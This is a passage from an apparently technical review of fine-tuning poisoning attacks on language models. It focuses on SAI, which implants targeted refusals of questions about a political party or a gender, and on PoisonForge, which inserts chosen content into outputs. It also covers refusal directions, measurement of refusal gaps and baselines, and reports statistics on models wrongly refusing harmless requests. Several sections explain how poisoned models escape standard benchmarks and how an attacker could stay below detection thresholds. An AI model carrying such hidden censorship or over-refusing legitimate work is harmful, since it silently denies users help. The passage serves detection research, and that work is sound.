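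All 100 prompts in the refusal run led to refusals, so the model could succeed by refusing everything. The experiment compares learning to refuse in general with learning new answers. It doesn't measure how hard it is to learn to refuse one topic while still answering questions about related ones. Learning to tell those topics apart may account for much of the effort in a real attack.

### The refusal direction

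Research on the inside of language models gives more direct support to the idea of a ready-made mechanism. As a model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation, and each layer of the model updates it. Arditi and colleagues recorded these activations in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They averaged them over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

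r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

This gives one candidate direction per layer at each of the last few token positions in the prompt. They kept the candidate with the strongest effect on refusals in a separate set of prompts.

Adding *r* to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga can be dangerous. Removing the part of each activation that lies along *r* made the models largely stop refusing harmful requests. Building this removal into the weights hardly changed most benchmark scores. Llama-3 70B, for example, scored 79.8% on the MMLU exam, compared with 79.9% before. It seems that refusal can change a great deal while most other abilities stay the same, which fits the nearly unchanged scores of poisoned models.

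A LoRA adapter could use this direction. The product BA that it adds to a weight matrix can, in principle, detect a feature of the prompt and add a chosen vector to the activations when that feature is present. If the feature is "mentions the Democratic Party" and the vector is close to *r*, the model will refuse questions about Democrats and treat other prompts much as before. However, fine-tuning on poisoned examples may not arrive at this solution.

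Arditi and colleagues warn that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, and the yoga reply does read as if the model considered stretching dangerous. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that separates the two. They found one direction for harmfulness, at the end of the user's instruction, and another for refusal, at the tokens that follow it. A poisoned model might therefore refuse questions about a party without representing them as harmful. Monitoring only for signs of harmfulness would then detect nothing unusual.

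Later studies also found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified sets of up to five independent directions whose combinations all control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared the directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks the model cannot do. The typical cosine similarity between directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of the 11 directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts by much the same amount, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced.

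If many directions lead to refusal, fine-tuning has many ways to produce it, which supports the claim that refusals are easy to implant. They may be harder to remove. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety.

Refusals of harmless requests also seem to differ from refusals of harmful ones. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied cases in which Llama-3.1-8B wrongly refused a legitimate task, such as translating an alarming sentence. The direction for these mistaken refusals had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests, and it varied from task to task. Removing the harmful-request direction reduced proper refusals more than mistaken ones. SAI also produces refusals of harmless prompts,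 so trying to repair a poisoned model by removing its general refusal direction may weaken its safety and leave some of the censorship in place. This is an extrapolation, because none of these studies examined refusals implanted by targeted poisoning.

### Whether SAI creates a refusal direction

Al Mamun and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in a poisoned Llama2-7B model. They ran the model on 100 questions about the Democratic Party that it refused and 100 questions on other topics that it answered. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for the answered questions from the average for the refused ones. From the resulting directions, they selected the one that best separated the two groups. Activations for the Democratic Party questions aligned strongly with this direction, and those for the other questions aligned much less. They conclude that the attack creates a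 new refusal direction for the target.

However, the two groups differ in topic as well as in whether the model refused, so the direction could simply represent the topic "Democratic Party". A language model has to represent what a question is about in order to answer it, so even an unpoisoned model would probably separate questions about the Democratic Party from questions about cooking or geometry. The separation itself is also not very informative, because when a direction is defined as one group's average minus the other's, the first group will score higher on it almost by construction, at least at the layer that supplied the direction. Al Mamun and colleagues do not describe a check on separate prompts.

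Maskey and colleagues ran into a similar problem. A simple classifier could tell their two kinds of refusal apart as early as the model's first layer, and they caution that it may have picked up superficial differences in the wording of the prompts. For their analysis of mistaken refusals, they also compared refused and answered prompts within the same task.

The equivalent control for SAI is to hold the topic fixed. A model poisoned at a 2% rate still answers some target questions, so there would be plenty of refused and answered questions about the same party to compare. A difference between the two groups could not come from the mention of the party, though it might still reflect narrower subjects, such as healthcare or elections. It would also help to run the original 200 questions through the clean baseline, which should answer nearly all of them. If the same direction appeared there,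 it would have to represent the topic.

The most convincing test would be to add the direction to the activations for questions about Republicans and see whether the poisoned model starts refusing them, then remove it from the activations for questions about Democrats and see whether the model answers them again. Adding random directions of the same size, a control that Joad and colleagues used, would show whether any disturbance has this effect.

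Comparing the direction with the one for harmful requests in the clean baseline would also be useful. Al Mamun and colleagues say that refusals are easy to implant because the model already has the mechanism, but also that the attack creates a new direction. Both could be true if the adapter learns a new way to detect the target and connects it to the old refusal mechanism. A strong match between the two directions, together with successful interventions, would support that account. Without a match, the model may have learned to refuse Democrats through a separate mechanism, and its earlier alignment would explain much less of the attack's ease.

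## Measuring targeted refusal and unequal treatment

To measure targeted refusal, an evaluator writes pairs of prompts, collects the model's replies, decides which are refusals and compares the rates. Each step involves choices that can change the result by more than a weak attack would. The evaluator also needs to know how unequally ordinary models treat different groups, because some models with no known poisoning also show large gaps.

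### Building the pairs and collecting replies

Paired prompts are identical except for the group or topic they name, like the test questions about men and other genders that Al Mamun and colleagues used. If a model refuses one prompt and answers the other, the difficulty of the question can't be the reason.

The paired prompts can also differ in who is asking. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two open models 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia and asked for one-sentence replies. In some runs, the user introduced himself as a sales executive and a White, Black or Singaporean man, so only one word changed between versions. In others, the user gave no introduction and wrote the instruction in standard, African American or Singaporean English.

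These runs show why both prompts in a pair need the same form. One of the models, Gemma-3-12B, often evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. It did so for 630 of about 2,200 sentences (29%) from the Black executive, but for only 95 (4%) from a user of standard English who gave no introduction. Most of that 25-point gap came from the introduction itself rather than race, since the White and Singaporean executives also got evasive replies about 19% of the time. The same problem affects Haq and Saldías's claim that dialect sharply reduces refusals, because the prompts in African American English had no introduction either. Those prompts got 116 evasive replies, slightly more than the 95 for standard English.

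Some questions, such as those about prostate cancer, make sense for only one group. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, therefore kept only prompts that could apply to any of the groups they studied. But this means a paired test can't cover the questions most specific to a target, which a censor might care about most.

Refusal rates also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used nine phrasings to ask 16 models how a person from a given group would label a text. When asked to rate offensiveness, Llama3-8B refused 55% of the time with prompts that left the form of the answer open, compared with 23% across all phrasings. An evaluator should use several phrasings, and the same ones for both groups.

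A model that picks its words partly at random may also refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B play 627 survey respondents three times. The model refused for 52, 64 and 55 respondents in the three runs, and for 107 different respondents in at least one run. Many studies avoid this variation by making the model choose the most probable token at every step, which makes the result repeatable but can miss refusals that users would see under ordinary settings.

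### Deciding which replies are refusals

Al Mamun and colleagues count refusals in two steps. A program first checks whether each reply opens with a known refusal phrase. GPT-4 then checks that the matching replies don't go on to give the information anyway.

The second step removes false alarms but can't recover refusals that the first step missed, because GPT-4 only checks the replies that the first step flagged. This is probably a minor problem for SAI, since the attackers trained the model on refusals with the usual openings. It would matter more for the models that Shu and colleagues poisoned, whose refusals gave made-up but plausible reasons. A refusal that begins by explaining that the question depends on current data may not match any phrase on the list.

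Evasive replies are easy to miss, and leaving them out can reverse the result. Of the 1,743 replies in which Gemma-3-12B failed to do what Haq and Saldías asked, only 38 were outright refusals. The White executive received 15 of those, more than any other user, so counting only outright refusals would make him appear the worst treated. When evasions are also counted, the Black executive fared worst by a wide margin. Haq and Saldías used a phrase list that included evasions, and it caught about 98.5% of the failures found in a manual check of 504 replies. But they built the list from replies to the same kind of prompt, so it would probably do less well on another task.

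Models can also decline without using any refusal phrase. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions about pictures, counts blank replies and general remarks about not judging people by appearance as refusals. A phrase list would miss the blank replies.

Partly helpful answers are even harder to measure. Khorramrouz and Levy sorted replies into compliance, refusal and partial refusal, in which the model does the task but adds a disclaimer or an ethical warning. They caught the obvious refusals with a phrase filter, then had each model judge the rest of its own replies. To check this method, two people labelled 500 replies. The method's F1 score, which reaches 100% only if it finds every case and raises no false alarms, was about 98% for refusals but between 52% and 58% for compliance and partial refusal. The two people agreed on fewer than half of the partial refusals. These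 categories also miss shortened answers, since a model can comply in two sentences for one group and two paragraphs for another.

Outright refusals are fairly easy to count. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used two judge models from different makers, which put Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on one set of harmless prompts at 8.61% and 8.71%. Their human check is less convincing. One of the researchers reviewed 50 replies on which the judges disagreed and reports agreeing with one judge on 47 and the other on 41. These counts can't both be right, because a single label can't match two judges who disagree, so they should total no more than 50.

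### The demographic parity gap

Let A(target) be the share of target prompts that the model answers and A(other) the share of comparison prompts that it answers. The demographic parity gap is

ΔDP = A(other) − A(target)

With 2% of the training data poisoned, the model in the SAI experiment refused 68% of questions about the target. If it refused 2% of the comparison questions, it answered 32% of the target questions and 98% of the others, so

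ΔDP = 98 − 32 = 66 percentage points

The same number comes from subtracting the two refusal rates, 68 − 2.

ΔDP gives the difference between two refusal rates but not the rates themselves. A model that refuses 98% of target questions and 32% of all others also has a ΔDP of 66 points, though it would be close to useless. A model that refuses everything has a ΔDP of zero. In the federated experiment, refusal rates of 59% on the target and about 10% elsewhere give a gap of only 49 points, because the spillover of refusals beyond the target lowered the measured bias while making the model worse for everyone. Evaluators should therefore report both rates alongside the gap.

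ΔDP also doesn't measure the quality of answers. The second model that Haq and Saldías tested, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused, so its ΔDP was zero. Yet across the two models, replies to the Black and Singaporean executives were slightly less similar to the original Wikipedia text than replies to the White executive. The difference was under 0.01 on a similarity score with a maximum of 1, which is too small for most users to notice. But a poisoned model could give one group much worse answers without changing ΔDP. Measuring slanted answers requires other methods, such as scoring them for stereotypes.

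Nor does a gap between topics translate directly into a gap between people. The Llama2-7B model poisoned against men refused 88% of questions about men and 3% of comparison questions, a gap of 85 points. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30% of men's questions are about men, compared with 10% of women's questions. The refusal rates that users experience would then be

men: 0.3 × 88 + 0.7 × 3 = 28.5%

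women: 0.1 × 88 + 0.9 × 3 = 11.5%

The gap between male and female users is 17 points, much smaller than the 85-point gap between topics. ΔDP measures unequal treatment of users only if they state their own group in the prompt, as in the ChatDoctor test.

### Sampling error

A refusal rate measured on 100 prompts is an estimate of the rate over all the prompts the evaluator could have written. For an observed rate *p* on *n* prompts, the usual approximate 95% interval is

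p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 90 refusals in 100 prompts, this gives 90% ± 6 points. The approximation is poor near 0% and 100%. The more accurate Wilson method gives roughly 83% to 94% for 90 refusals in 100, and about 0.6% to 7% for 2 in 100. If the 68% and 2% in the worked example each came from 100 prompts, the 66-point gap would have a margin of nearly 10 points either way. Al Mamun and colleagues averaged the 68% over four targets, which should roughly halve that margin, but they do not report intervals.

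Pairing allows a more sensitive test. The evaluator counts only pairs in which the model refuses one prompt and answers the other, because pairs with matching outcomes provide no evidence about unequal treatment. If the group made no difference, the model would be equally likely to refuse either prompt in the counted pairs. If there are six such pairs and the model refuses the prompt about the target in all six, the probability of a split that lopsided in either direction is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. A gap of 6 percentage points in 100 pairs can therefore be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

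These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. A hundred questions from one generator, many on the same few subjects, contain less information than a hundred unrelated ones, so the true uncertainty is larger than calculated. Testing many groups also produces false alarms, which matters when the evaluator has to search for an unknown target. If the model treats 40 groups equally, tests at the 5% significance level would still show a gap for about two of them by chance.

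### Gaps in models nobody is known to have poisoned

Ordinary safety training also produces differences between groups, so ruling out chance does not establish tampering. To study these differences, Khorramrouz and Levy turned 800 requests for demeaning content into templates and filled each one with 41 groups in turn, defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro at two safety settings.

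The models tended to refuse most often when the request targeted transgender people, Mexicans, Jews or Muslims, and least often when it targeted Americans, Canadians, the French or Taoists. The mix of responses differed significantly between groups for every model and attribute except gender in GPT-4o, but with 800 prompts per group, even small differences are statistically significant. The paper shows the rates for individual groups only in charts, so it gives no number for an evaluator to use as a threshold.

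A model should refuse harmful prompts, so groups with higher refusal rates on these prompts are better protected. By this measure, a model poisoned to refuse everything about Mexicans would look especially safe for Mexicans. Only harmless prompts can reveal that kind of censorship. Combining harmful and harmless prompts in one refusal rate is also misleading, because a group whose prompts are more often harmful will have a higher rate even if the model treats all groups alike.

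Al Hasan and Biswas separated them in an audit of more than 20 open models. Their largest source was ToxiGen, a collection of about 251,000 machine-written statements on 13 groups, half labelled toxic and half benign. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of the benign prompts overall, but 16.32% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who simply said they were proud to be Jewish.

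The ToxiGen prompts are not paired, so part of the difference may come from the content of the statements about each group. The type of prompt also has a large effect on refusals. The same Llama-3.1-8B refused only 0.53% of 7,201 harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia.

The table lists gaps that other studies found on harmless tasks, along with this one.

| Source | Model | Task | Refusal rates compared | Gap (points) |
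|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haq and Saldías | Gemma-3-12B | Completing a sentence | Black and White users, evasions included | 7.5 |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Llama-3.1-8B | Responding to benign statements | Jewish people 16.3%, all groups 8.6% | 7.7 |
| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues | Average of 16 models | Labelling a text as a member of a group would | Black 14.7%, able-bodied 4.2% | 10.4 |
| *VISTA* | Qwen2-VL | Answering questions about a pictured person | Asian 50.8%, Black 35.4% | 15.4 |
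| *Behavioral Coherence* | Llama-3.1-8B | Playing a respondent in an abortion survey | Race "Other" 75.0%, White 8.1% | 66.9 |

The gap in the abortion survey is as large as the one SAI produced with 2% poisoning. The gap probably overstates the effect of race, because the respondents also differed in age, education and religion, and the count includes anyone refused in at least one of three runs. Still, an evaluator who saw only the two rates could easily mistake this model for a poisoned one.

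Refusal rates vary more between models than between groups. When Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked models to rate offensiveness, Llama2-13B refused 87% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B never did. Llama2-13B refused about 75% of the time even when the prompt named no group, so naming one added only about 12 percentage points. In *VISTA*, four of the six models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. Newer Llama and Qwen models generally refused less than older ones, but the Gemma 2 models refused more than their predecessors. None of these studies covers the leading models of 2026, whose gaps may be smaller.

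### How large a gap suggests tampering

Al Mamun and colleagues describe a ΔDP above 20% as a high degree of bias. That may be a reasonable measure of harm to users, but it doesn't indicate where the bias came from. Because the natural gap varies so much between models and tasks, the evaluator should compare the suspect model with its clean baseline on the same pairs and subtract one gap from the other:

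excess gap = ΔDP(suspect) − ΔDP(clean)

If the clean baseline refused 10% of target questions and 3% of comparison questions, its gap would be 7 points. A suspect model with a gap of 66 points would then have an excess of 59 points. Other models and published averages are poor substitutes for the clean baseline because they can differ from the suspect model in ways other than the attack.

Someone who downloads an adapter usually has no clean baseline, because only the publisher has the training data. The base model without the adapter is the closest substitute, but fine-tuning on harmless data also changes how often a model refuses. Testing several other adapters for the same base model and a similar purpose would give some idea of how much the gap normally varies. No published study seems to have measured this variation, so any threshold is a matter of judgement.

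On unremarkable questions, a fairly small excess should raise suspicion. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked models whether one sentence follows from another, and hardly any refused at all except the two from the Llama 2 family. Ordinary caution would not easily explain an excess gap of 10 points over several hundred pairs about recipes or tax forms. On sensitive subjects such as abortion or race, natural gaps of 7 to 16 points are common and much larger ones occur, so an excess of 20 points or more over a clean baseline would be reasonable cause to investigate. A gap of that size would mean little without a baseline. Even a large excess shows only that the fine-tuning changed how the model treats the group, which badly chosen safety examples could do by accident.

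A cautious attacker could stay below these levels. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the model in the SAI experiment refused 14% of target questions, which would be a gap of about 12 points if it still refused 2% of other questions. A gap of that size is within the natural range for political questions. If a clean baseline model refuses 2% of both target and other questions, testing 100 pairs would measure the excess over that baseline to within about 8 points, and testing 500 pairs would measure it to within about 4.

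## Measuring whether general utility is preserved

An adapter that refuses questions about men will probably not stay in use for long if it also gets worse at arithmetic or starts refusing questions about women. Al Mamun and colleagues claim that SAI avoids these side effects and that, outside the target, a poisoned model stays about as helpful and safe as a clean one. Paired prompts test only part of that claim. The rest needs other tests, and a test that is too small or measures the wrong thing will nearly always support the claim, because it will find no loss even if there is one.

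### What has to stay the same

The poison must not make the model refuse more harmless prompts outside the target. A clean model refuses some of these prompts too, so the figure to report is a difference, with both rates taken from the same prompts:

spillover = refusal rate of the poisoned model − refusal rate of the clean baseline

Al Mamun and colleagues report only the poisoned models' rates, which were between 1% and 4% in the main experiment. Measured spillover can't have been higher than these rates and was probably lower.

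The result also depends on which prompts the evaluator picks. A model poisoned against the Democratic Party is more likely to refuse a question about Republicans than one about cooking. Al Mamun and colleagues describe their comparison prompts as unrelated topics, but questions with only the group changed test closely related topics, where spillover is most likely. These questions don't cover the recipes, spreadsheets and cover letters that make up much of what people ask an assistant for.

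Scores on ordinary tasks and refusals of harmful requests must also stay close to the clean baseline. They need separate tests because an attack can damage safety without making the model less helpful. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024), malicious participants trained on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attack was meant to leave replies to ordinary instructions unchanged, and it reduced the shared model's safety rate by as much as 70%.

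### Why ordinary benchmarks miss a targeted refusal

Suppose a share *f* of the items in a benchmark touch the target, and the poisoned model refuses a share *r* of those. Even if the clean baseline would have got every one of them right, the score falls by at most

f × r

If 0.2% of the items touch the target and the model refuses 90% of them, the loss is 0.002 × 0.9, or 0.18 percentage points. A model that gets 70% of 1,000 questions right has a standard error of

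√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

so the loss is about an eighth of the standard error. To detect it reliably by comparing two overall scores, an evaluator would need roughly a million questions per model.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing the two models question by question, which removes the noise from some questions being harder than others. But a test of 1,000 questions would still contain only about two on the target, and a couple of refusals are easy to miss among answers that change for other reasons. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) ran one unmodified model twice on 40 difficult maths and programming problems. The two runs were both right or both wrong on only 31 of them.

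In some benchmarks, more than a tiny share of the items touch the target. MMLU has several sections on law, so refusing legal questions could in principle lower a model's score by several points. In practice, a model that refuses every legal question from users might still score normally on those sections, because the usual software for MMLU and similar multiple-choice tests doesn't have the model write a reply. It compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and takes the most likely one as the answer, so the model has no way to refuse.

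Benchmarks are also poor at detecting spillover. Suppose the poison made a model refuse an extra 2% of all questions, and it would have got 70% of those right. Even if the benchmark's format allows refusals, the model's score would fall by only 1.4 points, which is about one standard error on a test of 1,000 questions. Yet one unexplained refusal in every 50 requests would annoy a regular user.

Average scores can hide changes much broader than refusals on one topic. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a model on subtly harmful medical advice and tested seven aspects of its behaviour. In a small preliminary run, the model's rate of acceptable answers fell by about 18 points on questions about seeking more resources or access for itself, but its overall score did not change.

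### How the SAI study measured helpfulness

Al Mamun and colleagues measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, a benchmark that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, split evenly across eight categories such as writing, reasoning, maths and coding. A strong model, usually GPT-4, grades the replies. Al Mamun and colleagues scored only the first reply in each conversation because they had trained their models on single exchanges.

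To measure safety, they gave each model 200 harmful prompts, 100 from each of two public collections, and had MD-Judge, a language model specialised in rating safety, assess the replies. The table gives the lowest and highest score for each poisoned model across the four targets.

| Model | MT-Bench, first reply | MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 3.39–3.47 | 91–95 |
| Llama-13B | 3.53–3.61 | 93–96 |
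| Llama2-7B | 4.12–4.20 | 94–96 |
| Falcon-7B | 3.32–3.36 | 87–91 |

The text of the paper gives a range of 3.43 to 4.16 for helpfulness scores averaged over the targets. This range leaves out Falcon-7B, which averaged 3.34.

Helpfulness depends little on which target the attacker chose, and the differences within each row are too small to interpret. When Kaplan had a judge model rate two replies from the same unmodified model on a seven-point scale, the difference between the two ratings had a standard deviation of 0.94. Two identical models compared on 80 questions could therefore differ by 0.2 points on average by chance.

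The more important comparison is with unpoisoned models. Al Mamun and colleagues report that the poisoned models were at least as helpful as the clean ones. However, they show the clean models' scores only in a chart and do not say whether those models had the same fine-tuning apart from the poison, as a clean baseline should.

Al Mamun and colleagues probably also misstate the MT-Bench scale. They say that scores run from 1 to 5, but Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade on a scale of ten. On a five-point scale, the 4.16 for Llama2-7B would correspond to about 8.1 out of ten, higher than the 7.94 that GPT-3.5 received in the original paper. A 7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on Alpaca examples is very unlikely to be that good, so the scores are probably out of ten.

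Read that way, the poisoned models were weak assistants. The poisoned Llama-7B averaged 3.43, while the Alpaca-7B model that Zheng and colleagues tested, which has the same base model and similar training data, scored 4.54. The poison may not be responsible for the gap, because Al Mamun and colleagues trained an adapter on fewer examples for many more passes, and their judge may have been a different version of GPT-4. Numerical scores for a clean baseline would show how much of the gap, if any, came from the poisoned examples.

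### What those scores leave untested

Factual knowledge is the largest omission. Helpfulness and knowledge scores can change by very different amounts. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 good conversations, its MT-Bench score more than doubled, from 2.74 to 5.95, but its MMLU score rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. A model might also lose knowledge while keeping a pleasant, well-organised style that the judge scores highly. This risk seems real for SAI, because it makes 100 passes over 10,000 examples, and that much training could make a model lose knowledge that the examples don't cover.

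MT-Bench has ten maths and ten coding questions, so it could detect only severe damage to those skills. The judge is also unreliable on maths. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements on maths questions, and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution.

The main experiment scored only the first reply, so it didn't test how the model behaves later in a conversation. If a user mentions the target in the fifth message of a long exchange about something else, the model might refuse that one question, refuse everything that follows, or carry on as normal. Which of these happens matters to the user and to an attacker who wants the model to seem normal.

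MD-Judge scores fall when a model's safety is damaged. In the federated experiments, the shared model scored 95 when the participants used safety examples and 38.5 when they did not. With 200 prompts, a score of 94 has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the results rule out a large decline in safety but not a small one.

However, SAI was always likely to pass this test, because a model that refuses every request gets a perfect safety score. The result therefore has to be read alongside spillover.

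### PoisonForge

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses a more careful protocol for a related attack. The attacker wants the model to insert chosen content, such as the year 1997 or the word "Guatemala", rather than refuse, whenever it does a particular task, and to behave normally on every other task. As with SAI, the attack uses no secret trigger.

The benchmark separates benign tasks from three target tasks, which are writing a poem from a title, writing a story around given facts, and expanding a short summary of an event into a story. For each run, Sun and colleagues took 50 examples from each of 20 benign tasks and added 10 poisoned examples of a target task, a poisoning rate of about 1%. They tested the model on 500 new prompts for the target task and 500 prompts from 50 benign tasks that had not appeared in training. The success rate is the share of target outputs that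 contain the chosen content, and the spillover rate is the share of benign outputs that contain it.

The experiment covered 12 open models from five families, with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. Each model was tested with 16 versions of the attack, which varied in the kind of content (a year, an animal, a place or a person's name), whether the attacker wanted one fixed word or any member of a category, and whether each poisoned example mentioned that content once or five times.

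On the poem task, the average success rate over all models and versions was 38.8%. In its most vulnerable version, every model except Mistral-7B exceeded 70%, and Qwen-3-8B had the highest rate, 91.5%. Model size made no clear difference. The other two tasks were harder to poison, with averages of 22.0% and 12.3%, perhaps because they leave the model less freedom over what to write. The headline figure of 70% therefore assumes that the attacker has found the best version for a given model on the task that is easiest to poison.

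Spillover averaged 0.47%, consistent with the abstract's figure of below 0.5%, but some models exceeded that: Llama-3.1-8B had 1.38%, Mistral-7B 1.33% and Yi-1.5-9B 0.74%. The worst single version reached 6.6%, or about 33 of the 500 benign outputs. Those outputs would look like occasional oddities if they were spread over 50 tasks. But if they were concentrated in four tasks with ten prompts each, the chosen content would appear in most outputs for those tasks, and anyone using the model for one of them would soon notice.

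Sun and colleagues measured general utility with MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). They ran these tests for only one of the 16 versions, a strong one that inserts a year. Scores rose or fell by an average of 1.0 percentage point across the 36 combinations of model and test. The largest change was a 3.4-point gain by Qwen-2-14B on ARC-Challenge, and the largest loss was 2.4 points, by Gemma-2-9B on HellaSwag.

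Sun and colleagues conclude correctly that standard evaluation does not detect the attack, but these tests had almost no chance of detecting it. None of the test items involves writing a poem, so none touches the target, and with multiple-choice scoring the model has no text in which to insert a year. The small changes are evidence that the poisoning did little damage to other abilities, but they don't show how well the attack would evade a test that included some creative writing.

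Spillover of refusals is also harder to measure than spillover of inserted words. None of the original models produced the chosen content on the benign tasks, so Sun and colleagues could attribute any appearance of it to the poison. But clean models refuse some harmless requests, so for SAI an evaluator would have to run the clean baseline on the same 50 tasks and subtract its refusal rate.

### Why the choice of baseline matters

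*PoisonForge* counts an attack as successful only if output quality on benign tasks stays comparable to that of a model trained on clean data alone. However, Sun and colleagues compared the poisoned models' benchmark scores with those of the original models before fine-tuning, so any difference combines the effects of the 10 poisoned examples and the 1,000 ordinary ones.

The paper's results suggest that the ordinary examples had an effect. Nine of the twelve models improved on ARC-Challenge, and the average change was a gain of 0.9 points. Learning to put a year into poems is unlikely to have improved a model's answers to school science questions. If the fine-tuning did help, a baseline fine-tuned on clean data might have gained more. For example, if that baseline gained 3 points and the poisoned model gained 1, the poison would have lowered the score by 2 points, but the published comparison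 would show an improvement.

The change in general utility also depends on the training method. When Sun and colleagues updated all the weights of Gemma-2-9B instead of training an adapter, its HellaSwag score rose by 0.2 points rather than falling by 2.4. But the attack also mostly failed under that method, with an average success rate of 4.7% over three models, compared with 43.1% for adapters. The 2.4-point loss might therefore come from the poison or from adapter training itself. Training an adapter on the 1,000 clean examples alone would distinguish between these explanations.

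The error from using the original model as the baseline can be much larger for chat models, because fine-tuning improves them so much. Zheng and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B scored 2.74 on MT-Bench before fine-tuning and 4.54 after training on Alpaca data. A poisoned version that scored 3.5 would beat the original model by about 0.8 points but still be about one point worse than the model fine-tuned on clean data.

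Comparing a poisoned model with the original model, rather than with one fine-tuned on clean data, tends to exaggerate the damage to safety. In Kaplan's experiments on medical advice, the original model refused 87% of harmful requests, a version fine-tuned on correct advice refused 79%, and a version fine-tuned on harmful advice refused 62%. Harmful advice seems to have lowered the refusal rate by 25 points when compared with the original model, but by only 16 when compared with the version fine-tuned on correct advice. The test used only 35 harmful questions, so the drop from 87% to 79% could be due to chance, but other studies have also found that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals.

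Comparing the poisoned model with a clean baseline isolates the effect of the poison, but doesn't show whether the finished adapter is any good. If 100 passes over the data damaged both models equally, the comparison would show no loss of utility, and users might still prefer a rival adapter. An attacker who wants downloads has to care about the adapter's overall quality too, so scores for the original model and a popular adapter are worth reporting alongside those of the clean baseline.

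### Measurements that would justify the claim

Most claims of preserved utility rest on a difference that is small or not statistically significant. This is weak support because a small test rarely detects a real difference. Kaplan's work on inference optimizations instead uses an equivalence test. Before the experiment, the researcher fixes a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and may claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

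For example, set a margin of 2 percentage points in either direction and give the poisoned model and its clean baseline the same 1,000 questions. Suppose 10% of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The 90% interval then extends about

1.645 × √(0.10 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 points

to either side of the observed difference. If the poisoned model scores 1 point lower, the interval runs from −2.6 to +0.6. It includes zero, so the loss is not significant, and many papers would report that utility was preserved. But it also includes losses of more than 2 points, so the models fail the equivalence test. The researcher has to fix the margin in advance because it would otherwise be easy to choose one just wide enough for the result.

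The table lists suggested tests for a model with implanted refusals. The margins are judgements about what users would notice, and others might reasonably choose different ones.

| What to compare with the clean baseline | Prompts needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless questions about close neighbours of the target | 500 | At most 2 points higher |
| Refusals of harmless requests from many unrelated tasks | 1,000 | At most 1 point higher |
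| Accuracy in knowledge, maths and code, each tested separately | 2,100 each | 2 points either way |
| Quality of replies in conversations of several turns | 200 | 0.3 on a seven-point scale |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 350 | 5 points either way |

The numbers of prompts are rough. For the refusal and accuracy tests, they give a model with no real loss at least an 80% chance of passing, assuming that the poisoned model and the baseline differ on 10% of the accuracy questions and harmful requests, 3% of the questions about close neighbours and 1% of the unrelated requests. They also assume that the prompts are independent. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing model evaluations, notes that standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones when they allow for repeated sampling of the same item. For conversations, 200 is a generous allowance because Kaplan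 measured the noise in single replies.

The knowledge, maths and code tests should be ones on which the clean baseline scores well above chance, which was not true of the exam that Shu and colleagues gave their OPT models. For safety, the margin has to apply in both directions, because a rise in refusals of harmful requests may mean that the model has become more cautious in general.

Two training runs on the same data give slightly different models, so one clean baseline isn't quite enough. Training at least two clean models and comparing them shows how large a difference can arise without any poison. If two clean models differ by 1.5 points on a maths test, a 1-point gap between a clean model and a poisoned one is no evidence of damage.

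Models that can reason before they answer should be given every test twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. Kaplan fine-tuned such a model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful. With reasoning on, its answers to questions about seeking resources or access were indistinguishable from those of the clean baseline. With reasoning off, it gave acceptable answers 30 points less often. Nobody seems to have checked whether spillover from targeted refusals also depends on the reasoning mode. But operators switch reasoning off to save time and money, and a test in one mode would not reveal a problem that appears only in the other.

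## Poisoning that biases answers instead of blocking them

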